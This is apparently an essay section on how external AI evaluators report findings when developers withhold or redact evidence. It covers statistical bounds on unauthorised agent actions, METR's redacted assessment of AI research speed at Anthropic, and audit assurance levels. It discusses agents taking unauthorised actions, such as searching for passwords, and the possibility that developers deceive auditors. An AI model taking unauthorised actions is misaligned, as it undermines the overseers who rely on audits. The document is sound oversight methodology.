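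Employees can tell an evaluator which records exist, what they mean and where two teams understood a question differently. But they can't report what nobody in the company noticed, their memories may be wrong, and fear of dismissal may keep them quiet even if the law protects whistleblowers. An evaluator should ask several people in different jobs the same factual questions, keep their names out of the report and check their answers against documents.

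Public traces include earlier versions of a report, later system cards, customers' complaints and tests of the released model. They are easy to collect and do not require the developer's permission. For instance, while METR's first review was still under way, Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 described how the company had dealt with training pressure on the chain of thought in several models, including Opus 4. Such disclosures let outsiders check an earlier statement, but often only after the company has released the next model. Public traces also reveal little about models that never leave the company.

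In the database example, the developer may control both the agent's tool log and the database's access log, and employ the engineer who knows whether the agent had permission. The evaluator should then ask for a copy of the access log taken directly from the database before anyone prepares a summary.

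## Stating a conclusion when evidence is missing or redacted

By the end of an assessment, an evaluator has usually failed to obtain some records and read a few others that it is not allowed to publish. The conclusion should distinguish between the two, because a record the evaluator never saw could overturn the verdict, while an unpublished one that it read mainly limits how far readers can check its judgement.

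### Listing what the evaluator saw

Before writing a verdict, the evaluator can fill in a table like this one for the example claim that the model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 of 1,000 agentic tasks:

| Status of the evidence | Example | How the gap could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Examined and published | Counts from 3,000 randomly drawn task logs | No gap; readers can check the arithmetic and dispute the definitions |
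| Examined but not publishable | Chains of thought that describe the company's internal tools | Another expert might interpret the same text differently |
| Requested and refused | Logs of 1,000 tasks for one customer | They could contain enough unauthorised actions to refute the claim |
| Never requested | Logs from a team the evaluator did not know about | Unknown; the evaluator should explain how it looked for such teams |
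| Kept secret by the evaluator | The wording of hidden test tasks | Readers cannot judge how realistic the tasks were |

Buck, a researcher at Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong under his first name, points out that assessors hide their own information as well as the developer's. He gives METR's and UK AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities as examples.

The evaluator should also distinguish whether the evidence supports the claim from whether the evaluator believes it. In its May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR (2026) addressed the support explicitly, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." In the updated version, METR tried to mark every point where it relied on non-public evidence, and told readers that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the public report.

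### Saying how much a redaction matters

An evaluator can often describe a redaction without revealing its contents. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed the cuts in an online comment. The cuts were details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of them had affected the conclusions.

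METR has since put a redaction statement at the top of its reports. The wording varies, and so does what a reader can infer from it:

| Report | METR's statement, in brief | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | The cuts did not affect the conclusions | METR would have concluded the same from the published evidence |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Apart from the cuts noted in the text, none was important to the conclusions | The main gaps are visible, if METR judged importance correctly |
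| Review of Anthropic's chapter on automated R&D, November 2026 | The text describes every cut that was important to the conclusions | The subject of each important gap, but not its contents |
| Assessment of AI R&D acceleration, November 2026 | Anthropic cut most of the most informative evidence | The conclusions rest largely on evidence that readers cannot see |

### "We found no problem"

An evaluator who had read no logs could truthfully write "We found no unauthorised actions". The statement is informative only if the evaluator had a good chance of finding any that occurred. Planting examples of unauthorised actions in the logs and counting how many the evaluator finds can help estimate that chance.

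Suppose the reviewers notice 80% of the planted cases. Reading 3,000 logs is then equivalent to reading 2,400 without missing anything, and the 95% upper limit on the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. The reviewers would have to read 3,750 logs and find nothing to bring the limit back to 0.1%. With the original 3,000, the evaluator could still write: "If the agents had taken an unauthorised action in 1 of 500 tasks, we would have had a 99% chance of noticing at least one." At 1 in 1,000, the chance would be 91%. Planted cases may be more obvious than real ones, so the evaluator should publish a few examples.

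Sometimes an evaluator has to admit that it probably could not have found a problem. Apollo Research did this when it declined to treat GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### When the developer withholds 1% of the tasks

Now suppose the reviewers miss nothing, but the developer withholds some of the logs. Its agents completed 100,000 tasks last month, and it refuses access to the logs of 1,000 (1%). The evaluator draws 3,000 of the other 99,000 tasks at random and finds no unauthorised action. By the rule of three, the rate of unauthorised action among those 99,000 is at most about 0.1%, or about 99 tasks.

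The evaluator knows nothing about the 1,000 withheld tasks. If the agent took an unauthorised action in every one of them, the total could be as high as 99 + 1,000 = 1,099 tasks, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the limit in the claim.

More generally, if the developer withholds a share *w* of the tasks, the visible tasks have an upper limit of *u*, and the evaluator assumes that a share *f* of the withheld tasks went wrong, the limit for all tasks is (1 − *w*) × *u* + *w* × *f*. With *u* at 0.1%, this gives:

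| Share withheld | 0.1% of withheld tasks went wrong | 1% went wrong | 10% went wrong | All went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.19% | 1.1% | 10.1% |

Even if the evaluator read all 99,000 visible logs and found nothing wrong, the overall rate could still be as high as 1%, because all 1,000 withheld tasks could have gone wrong. To support the claim, the evaluator needs some reason to believe that fewer than 10% of the withheld tasks went wrong.

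The evaluator also needs an exact count of the withheld tasks. Suppose it drew 3,000 tasks from the full list, the developer refused to share 30, and the evaluator found no unauthorised actions in the rest. The share withheld is again 1%, but it is now an estimate from a sample. If the evaluator counts all 30 as unauthorised actions, the upper limit rises to about 1.35%.

### When the worst case is too harsh

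Agents that misbehaved in at most 1 of 1,000 visible tasks are unlikely to have misbehaved in every withheld one. Assuming this worst case is most likely to be too harsh if the developer chose what to withhold by a rule unrelated to behaviour. For example, a contract signed beforehand might forbid the developer to share one customer's data, whatever the agents did with it.

The worst case deserves more weight if the developer chose which tasks to withhold after seeing the results, or if it withheld them for security reasons. A company's security team is likely to restrict logs in which an agent broke into something, so even an honest policy could remove most of the unauthorised actions from the sample.

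Several kinds of evidence could justify a milder assumption:

- a dated document showing that the rule for withholding logs is older than the tasks;
- basic facts about the withheld tasks, such as their length, the agents' permissions and how many crashed, which the evaluator can compare with the visible ones;
- a record from another system, such as the database's access log, that covers the withheld tasks too;
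- a random sample of the withheld logs, which one member of the evaluator's team reads on the developer's premises.

A random sample is the most useful of these, and it can be small. If the evaluator reads 60 of the 1,000 withheld logs and finds them clean, at most about 5% of the withheld tasks, or 50, went wrong. If it also reads 6,000 visible logs instead of 3,000 and finds them clean, the limit for the visible tasks falls to 0.05%, or about 49 tasks. The two limits add up to just under 100 tasks, so the evidence would support the claim. The evaluator should mention that each is a 95% limit, so its confidence that both hold could be as low as 90%.

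If the developer allows none of this, the evaluator has to decide how to score its refusal. Buck describes a trade-off. If the evaluator makes its best guess, a developer with unusually bad results does better by hiding them. If the evaluator assumes the worst, outsiders can't take its ratings at face value, and the developer can tell its staff that the evaluator has no idea what is going on. He cites AI Lab Watch, a project that rated AI companies on safety. It initially gave Google a poor security rating because Google had disclosed little, and some people at Google DeepMind then considered the project less credible.

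An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing both figures. In the example, it could report an upper limit of 1.1% if every withheld task went wrong, and 0.11% if no more than 1% of them did. It should then explain which assumption it finds more plausible and why. The developer still has a reason to cooperate, because it can lower the first figure by releasing more logs.

### METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic

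METR faced a much harder version of this problem in its assessment, published on 5 November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. The assessment was about the pace of research rather than alignment, but METR had to state a conclusion after Anthropic had cut much of the evidence for it.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi quotes METR's list of what it received: test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, staff surveys, measures of how much code the company wrote, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, within an agreed scope that excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

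METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR based this partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

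Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The full report METR submitted to Anthropic was about 100 pages long. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to METR, that table and the descriptions in the text cover every cut that mattered to its conclusions. Some of the cuts were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

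The cuts do not affect all the findings equally:

| METR's finding | What readers can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The growth of the benchmark index and its confidence interval | Scores of models that nobody outside can test, and more detailed estimates |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Summaries of interviews and staff surveys | How METR weighed evidence that had several plausible interpretations |
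| No major bottleneck is likely to stop progress in the next 12 months | METR's warning that its view changed several times and that it is not confident | The analysis of bottlenecks, which thezvi says Anthropic redacted |

The first finding is the easiest to check. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 already gave a figure of 1.7, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Once Anthropic releases those models, outsiders can test whether they reach the scores in the report.

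The staff surveys are visible but add little evidence. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

METR detailed its doubts about its own work. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it might exaggerate real progress, and Anthropic's earlier pace might have been unusually slow, but the index has also sometimes understated practical impact. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team also disagreed internally. Readers can learn from these admissions where METR might be wrong, but not whether it is.

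Two facts make the conclusion more credible, even without the missing evidence. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. METR also contradicted its host, Anthropic, writing that the company's August public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

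METR acknowledged that its report did not achieve "evidence transparency", because readers could not judge the evidence for themselves. The public had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

### Anthropic's reasons for the redactions

In the 5 November post that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. Besides the commercial reason, he argued that helping other developers go faster would worsen the risks that worry METR. He called this a trade-off and thought Anthropic had chosen correctly, but said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

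That argument hardly applies to evidence that would only show how confident METR should be, such as whether two internal measures agreed. A fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators said this overlap leads to disputes and redactions, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia in October. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a financial reason as well as a safety reason to protect its methods.

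On 27 November a UK parliamentary committee asked for the full text. A legislature can sometimes see evidence that a company will not publish, and thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly proposes that auditors publish a redacted report and give the full one to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would protect trade secrets from rivals, but a committee would need technical advisers to interpret what it received.

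### Publishing the evidence or certifying the result

The dispute over redactions reflects a disagreement about the purpose of outside evaluators. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, thinks it is too early for evaluators to concentrate on verifying companies' claims. In her view, the field first needs far more concrete evidence about the risk of losing control of AI and about how companies manage it. She wants evaluators to work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust evaluators' honesty, but not their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

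Brundage and his co-authors prefer confidential verification, in which auditors vouch for a conclusion without publishing all the evidence, as financial auditors do. Buck calls this step from private evidence to a public conclusion "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as a criticism.

The public's lack of expertise is a strong reason to rely on a trusted auditor when specialists agree on how to read the evidence. Few members of the public could interpret a company's training records, just as few could audit a bank. But financial auditors follow established accounting rules, and alignment has no equivalent. In the Anthropic assessment, both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine the evidence. Outside scientists might have interpreted it better, and Cotra adds that they have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do.

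Trade secrets are the main difficulty for Cotra's approach. She expects transparency to help developers learn from one another's safety work, since sharing details privately with competitors is legally and socially difficult. That is a good reason for a company to publish how it tests its monitors, provided the details do not help someone evade them. But publishing what makes research faster could help rivals in the way McCandlish fears. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some intellectual property. In the Hugging Face investigation, she and her colleagues published their methods but not their prompts or code.

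One reason to favour transparency is that readers need to judge the evaluators. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers cannot tell a careful investigation from a careless or overly friendly one. A commenter on Buck's post gave the example of the auditor Arthur Andersen, which stayed quiet about fraud at the energy company Enron to keep a valuable client. Brundage and his co-authors would address such conflicts of interest with disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. These rules can reduce bias, but they do not show whether an auditor's technical judgement is sound. A second evaluator with access to the full evidence could test that judgement without making the evidence public.

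In practice the two sides can agree on much. Buck uses "laundering" for conclusions that depend on unstated facts, such as "based on private facts, things look ok". He does not apply it to plain facts that readers cannot check, such as "we read 3,000 logs and found no unauthorised action". Cotra also accepts that readers must trust evaluators to report facts honestly. So when an evaluator cannot publish a log, it should at least publish the specific facts it took from it. For the example claim, those facts are mostly counts, which reveal little that a rival could use.

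### AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how far a conclusion depends on the developer's honesty. For this purpose, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They differ from the access levels described earlier, which list what an evaluator receives.

| Level | What the audit involves | What the auditor can conclude if the developer might be lying |
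|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit of particular systems, which relies heavily on information from the company | The conclusion holds if that information is accurate and complete |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company | Some false statements would probably come to light, but the auditor cannot exclude a careful deception |
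| AAL-3 | Fewer untested assumptions, across the company's systems and processes | Deception would be harder still, but the auditor cannot fully exclude it |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification designed to withstand deception | The developer has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters to the conclusion |

The paper explicitly states that an audit at AAL-4 can rule out significant deception. The entries for the lower levels follow from how much auditors take for granted there. In January 2026, Brundage and his co-authors considered AAL-1 the best of current practice, recommended it as a baseline for advanced AI in general, and proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

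No evaluator today can therefore rule out deception by a determined developer. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, such as extensive internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic supplied the data and chose which requests to refuse. The levels would help readers compare audits, although several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could gain work from wider auditing, including METR and Apollo Research. A level can't replace a description of the missing evidence, because very different evidence could be missing from two audits at AAL-2.

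Brundage and his co-authors also want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. A new checkpoint or a change in an AI model's permissions could cause a finding to lapse.

### A model statement of findings

Here is how an evaluator might report on the example claim. All the details are invented. In this example, the evaluator's staff noticed 80% of the planted cases in a review, so they read 3,750 logs instead of 3,000.

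> We assessed the claim that this model takes an unauthorised action in fewer than 1 of 1,000 agentic tasks. Our findings apply only to the checkpoint, harness and permissions that the company's internal agents used in October, not to the customer product. The company gave us a list of 100,000 tasks but withheld the logs of 1,000, citing a contract with one customer. We read a random sample of 3,750 of the other 99,000 and found no unauthorised action. Our reviewers noticed 48 of 60 planted cases, so if the agents had taken an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 tasks open to us, we would have had about a 95% chance of noticing at least one. This evidence supports the claim only for the tasks open to us. If every withheld task contained an unauthorised action, the overall rate could be as high as 1.1%. We think that very unlikely, because the contract is older than the tasks, but we have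 not read any of the withheld logs. If we read 300 of them, chosen at random, and found no unauthorised action, that upper limit would fall to about 0.11%. We also read the agents' chains of thought, but the company removed our quotations from them because they describe its internal tools. Our count does not depend on those quotations, but our impression that the agents did not search for passwords does, and readers will have to take it on trust. We compared the company's task list with the database's own access log and found no session without a matching task. This check would not reveal missing tasks that never touched the database, and we cannot rule out that the company deliberately left some out.
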